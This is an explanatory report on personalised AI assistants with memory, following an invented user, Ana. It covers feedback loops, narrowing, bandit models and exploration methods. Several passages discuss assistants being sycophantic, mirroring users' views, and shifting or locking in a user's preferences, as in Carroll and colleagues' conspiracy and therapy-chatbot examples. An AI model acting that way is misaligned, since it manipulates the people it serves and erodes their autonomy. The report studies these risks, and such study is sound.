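# Should a personal AI assistant be required to explore? Long-term learning from one user's reactions

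## How an assistant learns from one person's reactions

In this report, a personal assistant is an AI system that serves one person over months or years and adapts to that person. Familiar examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which are chat products built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it). ChatGPT got its first memory feature, which stores information about the user between conversations, in April 2024, and the other two have since got theirs. Memory revived a worry people already had about news feeds and video sites, that a system which adjusts to what someone likes may end up offering that person little else. One possible remedy is exploration, in which the system occasionally asks a question or gives an answer it does not currently rate best, either to learn something or to widen the range of what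 it offers. Whether anyone should require an assistant to explore depends a good deal on how it learns.

An invented user, Ana, asks her assistant for a news briefing every morning and sometimes for advice, such as whether to take a job offer or what to do about a quarrel with her sister. Once in a while she rates an answer. More often she asks a follow-up question about one item, writes "shorter, please", or just closes the app. The assistant can learn from all of these reactions, including the closed app. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates explicit signals, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit ones, such as the timing of a response. Explicit signals are informative but rare, so the assistant has to infer most of its information about Ana from implicit ones.

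### Three ways to carry something over

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its input, which is the text it is given for that answer. Tuesday's briefing can therefore affect Wednesday's only by changing the weights or the input.

The simplest way is to search Ana's old conversations and add the relevant passages to today's request. This takes effect immediately and keeps her own words, but space is limited. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework paper that classifies memory by where the information is stored, notes that a model's performance can fall sharply as its input gets longer, even within the length it officially supports.

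A system can instead store notes or a running profile ("prefers short items; follows central banks") outside the model and retrieve them when they seem relevant. Notes last, and a person can read, correct or delete them one by one. But a note records the system's interpretation of what Ana said, which may be wrong from the start or go out of date within months. A note also has no effect once searches stop retrieving it.

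The remaining option is to change the weights. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this from ordinary use. After the user replies to an answer, a second model judges whether the reply shows that the answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). It votes several times, and the majority becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge summarises it as a hint. Training then moves the weights towards what the assistant's model would have produced with the hint in its input. With simulated users from different professions, the assistant came to match each user's preferences in about 10 sessions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a similar method, with the user's follow-up message itself in place of the hint.

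Weight updates need no retrieval and may generalise beyond the case that produced them. They are also the hardest to undo, because nobody can pick out the lesson about central banks in the weights and delete it. The framework paper warns that repeated updating can turn passing feedback into lasting behaviour.

In late 2026, the first two methods are the common ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the newer version of the feature continually updates a broad summary of the user. OpenAI began with a list of saved memories. *Dreaming*, also from OpenAI, describes how the company added a background process in April 2025 that writes memories from many old chats, and released a much stronger version in June 2026.

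Claude works similarly. On paid plans it can search old conversations. On individual plans, including free ones, it also saves notes by topic during a chat, a feature that Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists as on by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts from the new date, even if the user never asked Claude to remember it. Claude does not store some subjects, including politics and religious belief, unless the user opts in. By default, Ana's notes could therefore cover central banks but not her political party.

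By default, Gemini takes key details and preferences from past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. By March, subscribers in the United States could also connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history, according to Google.

None of these makers' pages describes weights trained for one individual. OpenAI may use chats to improve its models, but the setting is accurately named "Improve the model for everyone". Ana's reactions are pooled with other users', and if they affect her assistant, they do so through a small change to everyone's.

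### Who writes the memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that users had asked for few of the notes ChatGPT kept about them. The study used the real logs of 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The logs held 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "note that" or "save", and found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. The system had created the other 96% unprompted.

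A keyword search will miss requests in unusual words ("keep in mind that I'm vegetarian"), so the true share of requests is probably somewhat above 4%, though unlikely to be far above. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a broader search that allowed for misspellings and several languages. They searched 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed 95.36% as automatic.

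Both studies cover the older list of saved memories, which OpenAI later said "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. But in the logged conversations that produced any memory, about one user message in eleven triggered an entry, and hardly any of those messages asked for one. This was consistent with OpenAI's help pages, which already said ChatGPT could save useful details on its own. A background process now writes the summary, so nearly all of the writing is automatic by design.

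Just over half of the memory entries in the study by Dash and colleagues contained something about the user's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded desires, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. Most entries were accurate. A language model acting as grader rated 77% of all entries as stated in or paraphrased from the user's own history, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the system stored "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been buying a present for someone else, and the system will start from that entry the next time the user asks for music.

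### The loop

That last step completes a feedback loop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper from DeepMind, models a single user and a system that recommends items to that user. Four of its quantities also apply to Ana's case, and giving them symbols makes the loop easier to describe.

- μ (mu) is her actual interest. For each kind of answer *a*, μ(*a*) is a number, large and positive if she is interested in it, negative if she is not. Nobody observes μ directly.
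- θ (theta) is the system's estimate, from which it predicts how she will react. In an assistant it consists of the notes, the profile, the retrieved chats and whatever the model makes of them.
- *a* is the answer she gets.
- *c* is her reaction.

At each step *t* the system uses θ to choose *a*, and Ana's reaction *c* depends on her interest in what she was given. Then two things can change:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad \mu_{t+1} = g(\mu_t, a_t, c_t)$$

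The first equation describes ordinary learning. On Tuesday the briefing leads with an interest-rate decision, Ana asks two follow-up questions, and the assistant raises its estimate of her interest in economics. The second equation matters more here because it describes how Ana's interest itself changes. By asking those questions she has learned some economics, so a story about bond yields means more to her on Wednesday than it would have on Monday. Her interest has grown because of what the assistant put first. If she had found the item dull, her interest could have fallen instead. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user whose interest in an item rises each time she clicks on it and falls each time she sees it and does not click. They leave *g* open in general, and whether real people behave like the example is an empirical question.

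The two changes are hard to distinguish using only *c*, which is all the system receives. If θ and μ both drift towards economics, the assistant's predictions about Ana keep improving, but the same record would result if she had always been an economics enthusiast. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the assistant found an interest she already had.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same division in different terms, separating the user's hidden, changing preferences from a stored estimate of them. It gives two reasons the estimate can be wrong. The estimate may be incomplete, as with a new kind of task, or the preferences may have drifted since it was formed. The arrow from *a* to μ represents the further possibility that the assistant itself contributes to the drift.

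There is some reason to expect that effect to be stronger for an assistant than for a video site, because an assistant composes its answers rather than picking from things other people made. Dash and colleagues observe that this lets it craft arguments and frame choices to suit the user. This probably matters more for Ana's quarrel with her sister than for her briefing, because she may adopt the assistant's account of the quarrel as her own.

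Some parts of θ carry more risk than others. Xu and colleagues distinguish preferences about manner, such as tone and style of reasoning, which are often stable across tasks, from preferences about topics and stances, which vary more with context. Ana loses little if the assistant settles permanently on short sentences, but she risks losing more if it settles permanently on central banks.

### The bandit model

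The simplest mathematical model of learning from reactions like these is the bandit model. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and imagines a gambler choosing among several machines, each with its own unknown payout rate. The learner repeatedly picks one option, called an arm, and sees the reward for that arm only. For Ana's assistant, an arm is a kind of answer, such as a briefing that leads with economics or one that leads with science, and the reward is a score of her reaction. If she gets the economics briefing on Tuesday, the assistant has no record of how she would have reacted to the science one.

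A greedy learner always picks the arm that looks best so far. Regret is the total reward a learner loses over time compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best single arm. Suppose Ana would welcome the economics briefing on 60% of mornings and the science briefing on 80%. An assistant that leads with economics every day for a year gives her 219 good mornings instead of 292, a regret of 73. This loss doesn't appear in the assistant's log, which records only that she was content three days in five.

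The makers do not describe their assistants as running a bandit algorithm, and the model is only an idealisation of them. OpenAI evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries context forward, follows the preferences a user has described, and keeps up with the passage of time. In bandit terms, the second standard rewards using the current estimate of the user's preferences, and none of the three rewards testing it. OpenAI demonstrates memory with a plan for a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Chinatown, Little India and the beaches of Sentosa. When it remembers that the user photographs wildlife and dislikes cramped seating, it suggests mostly gardens and animals, ranks the hawker centres (open-air food halls) last and advises skipping Sentosa. Most travellers would prefer this second plan, which is greedy in the bandit sense because it follows the current estimate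 without testing it.

The basic version of the model also assumes that the payout rates stay fixed, but in the loop above they may change because μ can respond to *a*. "The best single arm" may then depend on which arms the assistant has already chosen for Ana. Regret could be low because the assistant served her interests well or because its choices changed her interests.

### One user instead of millions

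Bandit methods were developed in settings with plenty of data, but one person produces little. In Zaman and Hoque's data, the median user had sent ChatGPT 427 messages in total, across all subjects, even after the researchers excluded the lightest users. Wang and colleagues also describe the data stream from one person's device as sparse.

Ana's reactions are sparse, so an assistant learns from them slowly. With the usual statistical safeguards, it takes about 80 trials each to distinguish a kind of briefing she likes 60% of the time from one she likes 80% of the time. At one briefing a day, comparing two kinds takes more than five months. Comparing ten takes over two years, and by then her interests will have changed for unrelated reasons. A news site with a million readers can make the same comparison within hours, but it learns only what its readers like on average.

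Ana can react in words, which give the assistant more information than clicks. A click carries one bit, while a comment like "less about the Fed, more about what it does to rents" contains both what was wrong and how to fix it. This is presumably part of why about ten sessions were enough for the simulated users. But people mostly comment on the answer in front of them, so Ana will seldom complain that a subject she has never come across is missing.

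Other people's data can fill part of the gap. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a few shared styles, including warm, impersonal, concise and thorough, as small add-on sets of weights. A selector then picks a style or a blend to suit each request, so no user needs a separate training run. This approach suits an assistant's manner, which comes in a limited number of kinds. Other readers' tastes give only a starting guess about whether Ana would like stories about glaciers if she saw a few.

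The two settings also differ in who bears the burden of exploration and who benefits. A platform can show an untried item to one user in a thousand and use the result for the other 999. Each exploratory briefing takes up one of Ana's mornings, and only her own later briefings can benefit from it. Its value to her therefore depends on how long she keeps using the assistant and whether her interests stay stable long enough for the results to be useful.

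## What it would mean for an assistant to narrow

People who worry that Ana's assistant will "narrow" may mean different things by it. The same confusion appears in earlier research on personalised filtering. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Eli Pariser warned that such filtering would change which ideas people meet, and researchers have looked for the effect ever since. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, coded 40 of these studies and found that they measured three different things: what a system shows, what its users click on, and what those users want. This partly explains why the studies disagree.

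For an assistant, it helps to separate four things:

- **A stuck picture.** The assistant's picture of Ana stops changing although it is wrong or out of date.
- **A shrinking offer.** The range of what it gives her gets smaller.
- **A narrowed user.** Ana's own interests or beliefs become fewer or more extreme.
- **Lost alternatives.** Ana loses the ability, or the occasion, to find what the assistant does not offer.

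In the feedback loop's notation, a stuck picture is a fault in θ, a shrinking offer is a change in *a*, and a narrowed user is a change in μ. Lost alternatives are mostly outside the loop, in the rest of Ana's life. Her clicks are not listed separately because they depend on both what she was offered and what she wants.

Jiang and colleagues use "filter bubble" for the shrinking range of what a system offers, and "echo chamber" for the narrowing of the user's own interests, which grow or fade with repeated exposure. Other writers make the distinction differently. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen uses "epistemic bubble" when a person's sources leave out relevant voices, and "echo chamber" only when a community has taught its members to distrust outside voices.

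### A stuck picture

Suppose the assistant noted in March that Ana was new to economics. By October she no longer is, but her briefing still explains what a basis point is. The briefing covers as many subjects as ever, her interests are as broad as they were, and she also reads a newspaper. The only fault is that the assistant's picture of her is out of date.

The most direct test would be to show Ana her profile every few months and count the entries she strikes out. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, instead generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. One user, for example, enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. The model must then choose among five answers, one of which is correct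 and another of which suits the old preference. If its mistakes were spread evenly, a quarter of them would be the outdated answer. The share was higher for all 25 models, though it averaged only 29.2%.

Failure to find the right conversation explains only part of this. When given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% of a 200-question sample correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised its score by 22 points.

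An assistant with an outdated picture of its user can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA* (2026), a paper on withdrawing outdated memories, a system that only added notes to its memory succeeded 14% of the time after a user's preferences had fully reversed, compared with 84% with no memory.

### A shrinking offer

The usual measure of range is entropy. Sort the assistant's answers into *m* classes and let *p_j* be the share that falls in class *j*. Then

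$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

*H* is zero if every answer falls in the same class. It reaches its maximum, log₂ *m*, if all classes are equally common.

Take the lead story of Ana's briefing over 20 mornings. In January, economics, science, the arts and local politics lead five times each. Every share is 1/4, so *H* = 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. In June, economics leads 17 times and the other subjects once each:

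$$H = 0.85 \times 0.234 + 3 \times 0.05 \times 4.322 \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to the power *H* gives an effective number of equally common subjects, which is 4 in January and about 1.8 in June. A plain count of subjects would be 4 in both months.

The answer depends on how the stories are sorted. June's 17 economics stories might range over rents, wages and trade, while January's four subjects might all have come from one newspaper with one set of politics. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a definition by Michiels and colleagues that counts it as a filter bubble when a person's recommendations grow less varied along any dimension, such as subject, source or political slant. Any entropy figure therefore needs a stated dimension and a stated population. The population matters because variety within one user's briefings differs from variety across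 users. A million people could each get a varied briefing that is identical to everyone else's. This distinction is central to *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024).

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the entropy formula to assistants. They put two answers in one class if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. They asked each of six models the same open-ended question ten times, varying what the model had to go on about the user. When a memory system selected or summarised the user's history, entropy was 34.7% lower on average than when the model read the whole history. In about a third of cases all ten answers fell into a single class, compared with about 6% when the model had no history. This measure differs slightly from the one in Ana's example, because she asks once each morning and gets one answer, and the other nine only show what she might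 have got.

An assistant can narrow what it offers even while its estimate of the user's interests stays accurate. Suppose it correctly estimates that Ana likes all four subjects and likes economics slightly more than the others. If the assistant is greedy, it will lead with economics every day, and *H* will fall to zero. Ana may hear about the other three subjects on the radio and stay just as interested in them.

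### A narrowed user

Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved from where they started, using the square root of the summed squared changes. They use "degeneracy" to mean that this distance grows without limit. The distance alone doesn't distinguish narrowing from widening. If Ana's interest scores for economics, science and opera go from (1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0) in a year, she has become more extreme. If they go to (1, 1, 2) instead, she has discovered opera. The distance is 2 in both cases, so one also has to look at how many interests she has and how much stronger the strongest is than the others.

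The scores should come from somewhere other than her reactions to the assistant, since those depend on what it offered. Surveys are one option. Li and colleagues had 160 people rate 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, seven times over 13 weeks. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the diversity of concepts in the messages that people send to a chatbot, which takes less effort but is noisier. Diversity rose in some of the data, but this may be because people had found more uses for the chatbot, which would be little evidence that their beliefs had broadened.

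Ana's interests could narrow without any help from the assistant. She might take an evening class, come to love economics and lose interest in everything else. The assistant detects the change but keeps offering all four subjects, and she skips the three that aren't economics.

### Lost alternatives

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines a user's recourse as the percentage of unseen items she could get the system to recommend by changing her ratings or reactions. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) defines a graded version, the highest probability she could achieve, using the controls she has, of being shown a given item.

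Some items may never be shown to any user. In the kind of recommender that Dean and colleagues analyse, each item is a point in space and each user is a direction. If the system shows only its top choice, it shows the item that lies farthest in the user's direction. An item surrounded by others is never the farthest in any direction. The system may therefore never show Ana a story that is part economics and part science, whatever she clicks on, because a purer economics story or a purer science story always ranks higher.

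Assistants are likely to score very well on recourse, which measures whether a user can get something by asking for it. Ana can type "tell me about glaciers" and get an answer, but she will do so only if glaciers cross her mind, and recourse doesn't measure whether anything prompts her to think of them. To measure that, one might count the other sources she consults in a month, or ask her which options she considered before she accepted the job offer.

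The user could lose the chance to notice what her assistant leaves out, even when nothing else is wrong. Her interests are broad, and the assistant understands them accurately and gives her a broad briefing, so she cancels her newspaper and stops browsing. If the assistant then dropped a subject, she would probably not notice.

### Specialisation, sycophancy and firm belief

Ana may want a smaller range, since a briefing for an economist should contain a lot of economics. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, offer two relevant measures. For each open-ended question, they pooled the answers that models gave to 50 different personas, about 20 answers in all, and marked which would be useful to each persona. *Coverage* is the share of the whole pool that a response includes, and *useful-item recall* is the share of the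 useful answers that it includes.

Say Ana asks how to spend a free Saturday, and 8 of the 20 pooled ideas would suit her.

| Response | Ideas given | Ideas that suit her | Coverage | Useful-item recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 8 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| Specialised | 6 | 6 | 30% | 75% |
| Narrowed | 3 | 3 | 15% | 37.5% |

Coverage falls in both of the responses that use memory, but recall falls only in the narrowed one. Ana would have no complaint about anything on the narrowed response's short list, so her reactions would not reveal the problem. Measuring recall requires somebody to decide what is useful to her, and a label based on her profile will miss something she would love that her profile doesn't predict.

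A preference can also be real but irrelevant to the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a parent who likes high-protein food and asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has come to like vegetables. GPT-4.1 applied the parent's preference to the child's meals, suggesting chicken rolls, tofu stew, an omelette, beef salad and a shrimp stir-fry.

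Sycophancy is a different fault from narrowing. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish excessive agreement or flattery from excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. Either can appear in a single answer, even in a first conversation, whereas narrowing is a lasting loss. An assistant can be sycophantic without narrowing if it applauds whatever Ana proposes, be it a new job, a pottery course or a move to Lisbon. It can also narrow to economics and still tell her bluntly when she is wrong. The two faults overlap when an assistant mirrors her viewpoint day after day, because the range of viewpoints in its answers shrinks. But Jain and colleagues found that mirroring increased only where the model could correctly infer a participant's politics, so an assistant whose picture of Ana has stopped updating may be bad at it.

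Ana can also become surer of something for good reason without narrowing. If she hears four independent and equally reliable estimates of next year's inflation, she should be more confident than if she had heard only one, because the standard error of their average is half that of a single estimate. Hearing the same estimate four times should not make her more confident. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's image of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and believes the headline more with each one. Ana could make this mistake without noticing. She tells the assistant that her sister is jealous, it saves a note, and a week later its advice assumes she is. Ana may mistake this for a second opinion. A reasonable check is whether the assistant would have answered differently if Ana had been wrong.

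### Four hard cases

Over two years, Ana tries climbing, joins a choir, takes up pottery and gives up chess for good. She compared chess with other interests before dropping it, and she now has more interests than before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preference change that comes from learning, after which a person is better informed about what she wants, from genuine changes of value. Ana's change looks like learning, and an assistant that kept sending her chess puzzles would be relying on an outdated picture of her. But she might have ended up with the same interests if the assistant had stopped suggesting chess first and she had then forgotten about it. Telling these histories apart requires knowing what she had the chance to compare. Even when she has compared her options, giving up chess may itself have made her value it less. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal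 and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option less after rejecting it, mostly when their preference was weak to begin with.

Suppose Ana becomes a committed vegan. The entropy of the assistant's dinner suggestions drops, and one of her beliefs becomes much stronger, which she means to last. By the definitions, both the offer and the user have narrowed. Asking whether she is better informed doesn't tell us if this is a problem, because *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that a genuine change of value leaves the new preferences no more informed than the old. Kanwal and Tran's view of preferences is more useful here. They treat preferences as layered, with passing wants at the bottom and values at the top, so Ana's new value has ruled out some of the wants beneath it, as a commitment is meant to. It therefore makes sense to measure the range of her dinners within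 vegan cooking. The assistant would be narrowing her options in a worse sense if it let the commitment affect questions it does not settle, for example by leaving unwelcome evidence out of an answer about iron deficiency.

What follows is less clear if the assistant caused the conversion. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Bob whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob never wants to see conspiracy material; afterwards, he always does. Ana's story could have the same structure, with films about factory farming in place of the conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story so that the influence seems welcome without changing the mathematics. Distinguishing Ana's case from Bob's therefore requires a view about autonomy, because measuring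 how far their interests moved is not enough.

**Ana sees varied news and still polarises.** Her briefing keeps its January entropy of 2 bits, with articles from left and right. Something like this may happen in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) that linked online services both to more polarisation between users and to more exposure to the side each user liked less. Nguyen's sense of "echo chamber" suggests one explanation. If Ana already believes that the other side's outlets are dishonest, reading them may only confirm that belief. An assistant could strengthen it without dropping any sources, by introducing each opposing article with a reason to distrust it. Ana would then have narrowed even though the range of articles she was offered had not, and sending her more varied articles probably wouldn't help.

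**The assistant keeps treating Ana as she was at 25.** If she has changed, its picture of her is out of date, and she will probably notice and complain. It is more troubling if she hasn't changed, and at 40 follows the same subjects and holds the same opinions because fifteen years of briefings were fitted to who she was at 25. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for a danger of this kind, which arises when a system judges everything it does by the user's initial preferences. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

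The assistant that keeps Ana at 25 could pass every test described so far. Its picture of her is accurate, what it offers her is as varied as ever, and the distance between her present and initial interests is zero. But she has missed changes she would almost certainly have gone through otherwise. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that what people care about shifts with age and with their roles in life. In Li and colleagues' survey, 17.5% of the planned events that people went through shifted two to five of six related preferences by at least three points out of seven within about two weeks.

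An assistant can therefore narrow someone's preferences by keeping them from changing. Ana's preferences should be compared with what they would have become without the assistant, rather than with what they were at the start. Nobody can observe how one person would have changed, but researchers could estimate it for groups by giving some users an assistant with memory and others one without, and following both groups for years.

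## Exploration, and what goes wrong without it

An assistant can settle on the wrong option even if Ana's interests and habits never change. Assume for now that they don't, so that only the assistant's beliefs about her can be wrong. Her briefing comes in two styles. Style A is a list of headlines and pleases her on 60% of mornings. Style B covers three stories in some depth and pleases her on 80%. The assistant doesn't know either figure. It tries each style once and is greedy from then on, meaning that it always picks the style with the better average reaction so far.

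There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that B fails on its one morning and A succeeds. B's average is then 0. A's average will drift down towards 0.6, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success. The assistant therefore never tries B again, and Ana loses on average 0.2 good answers per morning, or 73 a year, for as long as she uses it.

The true risk is higher than 12%. In another 8% of cases, both styles fail at first. If the assistant then breaks ties at random, it will keep whichever style succeeds first. That is A three times in seven, which adds 3.4 percentage points to the risk. An unlucky run of failures can also make the assistant drop B after a good start. So more than 15% of users like Ana end up with the worse style permanently.

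A greedy assistant can stay stuck on the worse option however much data it collects. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains why using decoys. A decoy is a false set of payout rates that gives the option the learner keeps choosing its true rate, but makes that option the best one. A world in which A pleases Ana 60% of the time and B only 50% is a decoy for the real one, and her reactions to ten years of style A would look the same in both. For problems with finitely many possible payout functions, the paper proves that a greedy learner can get stuck forever if a decoy exists, and otherwise does well. There would be no decoy if the assistant knew that the two rates added up to 140%, because learning A's rate would reveal B's, but people's tastes rarely follow a rule like that.

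### The price of a small floor

An exploration floor prevents the permanent loss. Say the assistant picks a style at random on 5% of mornings, with both styles equally likely, and is greedy on the rest. Once it knows B is better, it still gives Ana style A on 2.5% of mornings, so she loses 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005 good answers per morning, or about two a year. With the greedy assistant, she has a 12% risk of losing 0.2 per morning, which averages 0.024, nearly five times as much. Every user loses about two good answers a year with the floor, whereas with the greedy assistant most users lose none and about 12% lose 73 a year.

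The floor also works slowly for a single user. After the unlucky start, it makes the assistant try B about once in 40 mornings. B then needs two successes to raise its average from 0 to 2/3 and overtake A, which takes about 80 mornings even if both trials succeed. A 20% floor would shorten this to about 20 mornings, but it would cause a permanent loss of 0.02 per morning, almost as much as the average loss it was meant to prevent.

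### Ways to explore

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a briefing style at random on a fixed share of mornings. Ana would get occasional odd briefings, as frequently in year ten as in week one, and often in a style the assistant already knew she disliked. Other methods use what the assistant knows. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists optimism, sampling from current beliefs and gradual elimination alongside random choice. An assistant that can write and converse has further options, such as asking Ana what she prefers.

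Optimism means giving an option the benefit of the doubt until the learner has tried it often. The usual version is the upper confidence bound rule. As set out in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), it picks the option *a* with the highest value of

$$\hat{R}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n(a)}}$$

where R̂(*a*) is the average reaction to that option so far, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the learner has tried it, and *t* is the number of the current morning. Suppose A has pleased Ana on two of its first three mornings and B has failed on its only one. On the fifth morning A scores 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70, and B scores 0 + 1.79 = 1.79, so B gets its second chance within a week.

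Ana would see the styles alternate often at first and then gradually settle. For one person's mornings, the loss is large. Even if both averages sat at their true values, the rule would give her style A on about 73 of the first 365 mornings, which would mean about 15 fewer good ones. The rule is better suited to thousands of answers, because its total regret grows only with the logarithm of their number.

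Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each option instead of a single average. Each morning the assistant draws one value per option at random from these ranges, uses the option with the highest draw, observes the reaction and updates the ranges. If the assistant began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each style, then after one success for A and one failure for B it would still give Ana style B with probability 1/6 on the third morning. Its choices vary most while it is unsure, and it rarely uses a style that keeps disappointing her. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a version that also uses the user's current state in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*.

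With information-directed choice, the assistant picks the option with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information. A slightly different list of headlines might have an expected loss of 0.1 and yield 0.1 bits, for a ratio of 0.1. A long feature might have an expected loss of 0.2 but yield 0.8 bits, for a ratio of 0.05, so the assistant would send the feature. The exploratory mornings would look more deliberate to Ana, and some would differ sharply from what she was used to.

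The assistant can also show her two briefings side by side and let her pick. This gives her more to read, but if one of the pair is the current favourite, she never has to go without it. A direct comparison is fairer than ratings from different days, since she might have been in a bad mood on the morning she got style B.

*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines side-by-side answers with information-directed choice in a system called ID-TAP. The system starts each user with 400 candidate personas, which are short descriptions of how the assistant should behave. For each request, it writes one answer with the persona it rates best and one with a challenger. To choose the challenger, it estimates how much a comparison with each of the other 399 would reduce its uncertainty about the ranking. After ten comparisons, it writes the final answer. A model acting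 as judge preferred this answer to one written from the same history without choosing a persona 83.6% of the time, averaged over seven benchmarks. When Thompson sampling picked the pairs, the figure was 79.3%.

The users were simulated by a program that had a reference answer for each request and tended to pick whichever of the two answers was closer to it. In practice, Ana would have to read twenty drafts before each briefing. ID-TAP began to outperform the best competing method after about four comparisons, but that still means reading eight drafts, which is too many for a daily news summary. The method would make more sense for something she does rarely and cares about, such as a letter to her sister.

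Asking the user a question takes less of her time. PAHF, the system described in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, first checks its memory. If the request is ambiguous and it finds nothing relevant there, it asks, stores the reply and then acts. If the user corrects the result, it revises the memory. In one example, PAHF has stored that Kate likes Coke, so it brings her one without asking when she is sleepy. She then explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy.

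The paper's proofs show why the system needs both questions and corrections. Without questions, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. If the assistant may ask *k* questions per request, each with *m* evenly balanced answers, mistakes fall by a factor of roughly *m* to the power *k*, so two questions with four possible answers each cut them to about a sixteenth. Corrections deal with cases like Kate's, in which the assistant is confident but wrong, so it doesn't ask.

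But the proofs assume that the user can supply the right answer. Kate can, because she knows that tea exists. Ana has seen style B only once, didn't like it that morning, and doesn't know that it would please her four times in five. She is unlikely to request it, and if the assistant asked which style she preferred, she might well choose A. She can only find out how often she likes style B by getting several briefings in it.

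Finally, the assistant can sometimes ignore her profile and give her the briefing it would give a stranger. This tests the whole profile, while the other methods mostly test choices within it. If she likes the stranger's briefing as much as her own, the profile isn't helping. ID-TAP's evaluation does not include this comparison, since even its baseline answers draw on the user's history.

### Learning about Ana and widening what she meets

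Exploration meant for learning succeeds once the assistant has learned what Ana likes, even if she sees no more variety than before. Success can reduce that variety, because a bandit algorithm that works perfectly ends up giving her style B almost every morning.

ID-TAP explores to learn about the user. All 400 personas come from her own history, so no search of them will find a side of her that the history doesn't show. Its simulated users could not have rewarded such a find either, because they preferred whatever was closest to a fixed reference. PAHF also asks questions to learn about the user, but a question can widen her interests too if it names something new to her ("Would you like a story from outside politics and economics?").

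Exploration meant to widen a user's range needs a source of options outside the profile, has no natural stopping point, and is harder to evaluate. Suppose the assistant sends Ana an article about glaciers and she ignores it. An assistant exploring only to learn her interests would lower its estimate for glaciers and try something else. One trying to widen her range might send two more, because one article is a poor introduction. If her interests are fixed, this can only uncover interests she already has, but if exposure can create interests, it can do both more good and more harm.

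The difference matters for any exploration floor. A developer could meet a 5% floor by varying only the length of the briefing and never its subject. Ana's assistant would then learn how long she likes her briefings to be, but not whether other subjects would interest her.

### Whether language models explore unprompted

Without such a rule, Ana's assistant explores only if its language model does so by itself. Researchers test whether models do this by having them play text-based bandit games. The model reads a description of the options and a record of past choices and rewards, then chooses again.

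In early tests, language models explored poorly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a game with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt and 500 rounds, in more than 60% of runs GPT-4 abandoned the best button early and never returned to it. The only set-up that worked well used GPT-4, hinted that exploring might be wise, had the model reason step by step, and replaced the raw record of past rounds with averages that a separate program had calculated. It failed without those averages. An assistant that retrieves fragments of old chats has something closer to the raw record than to the averages.

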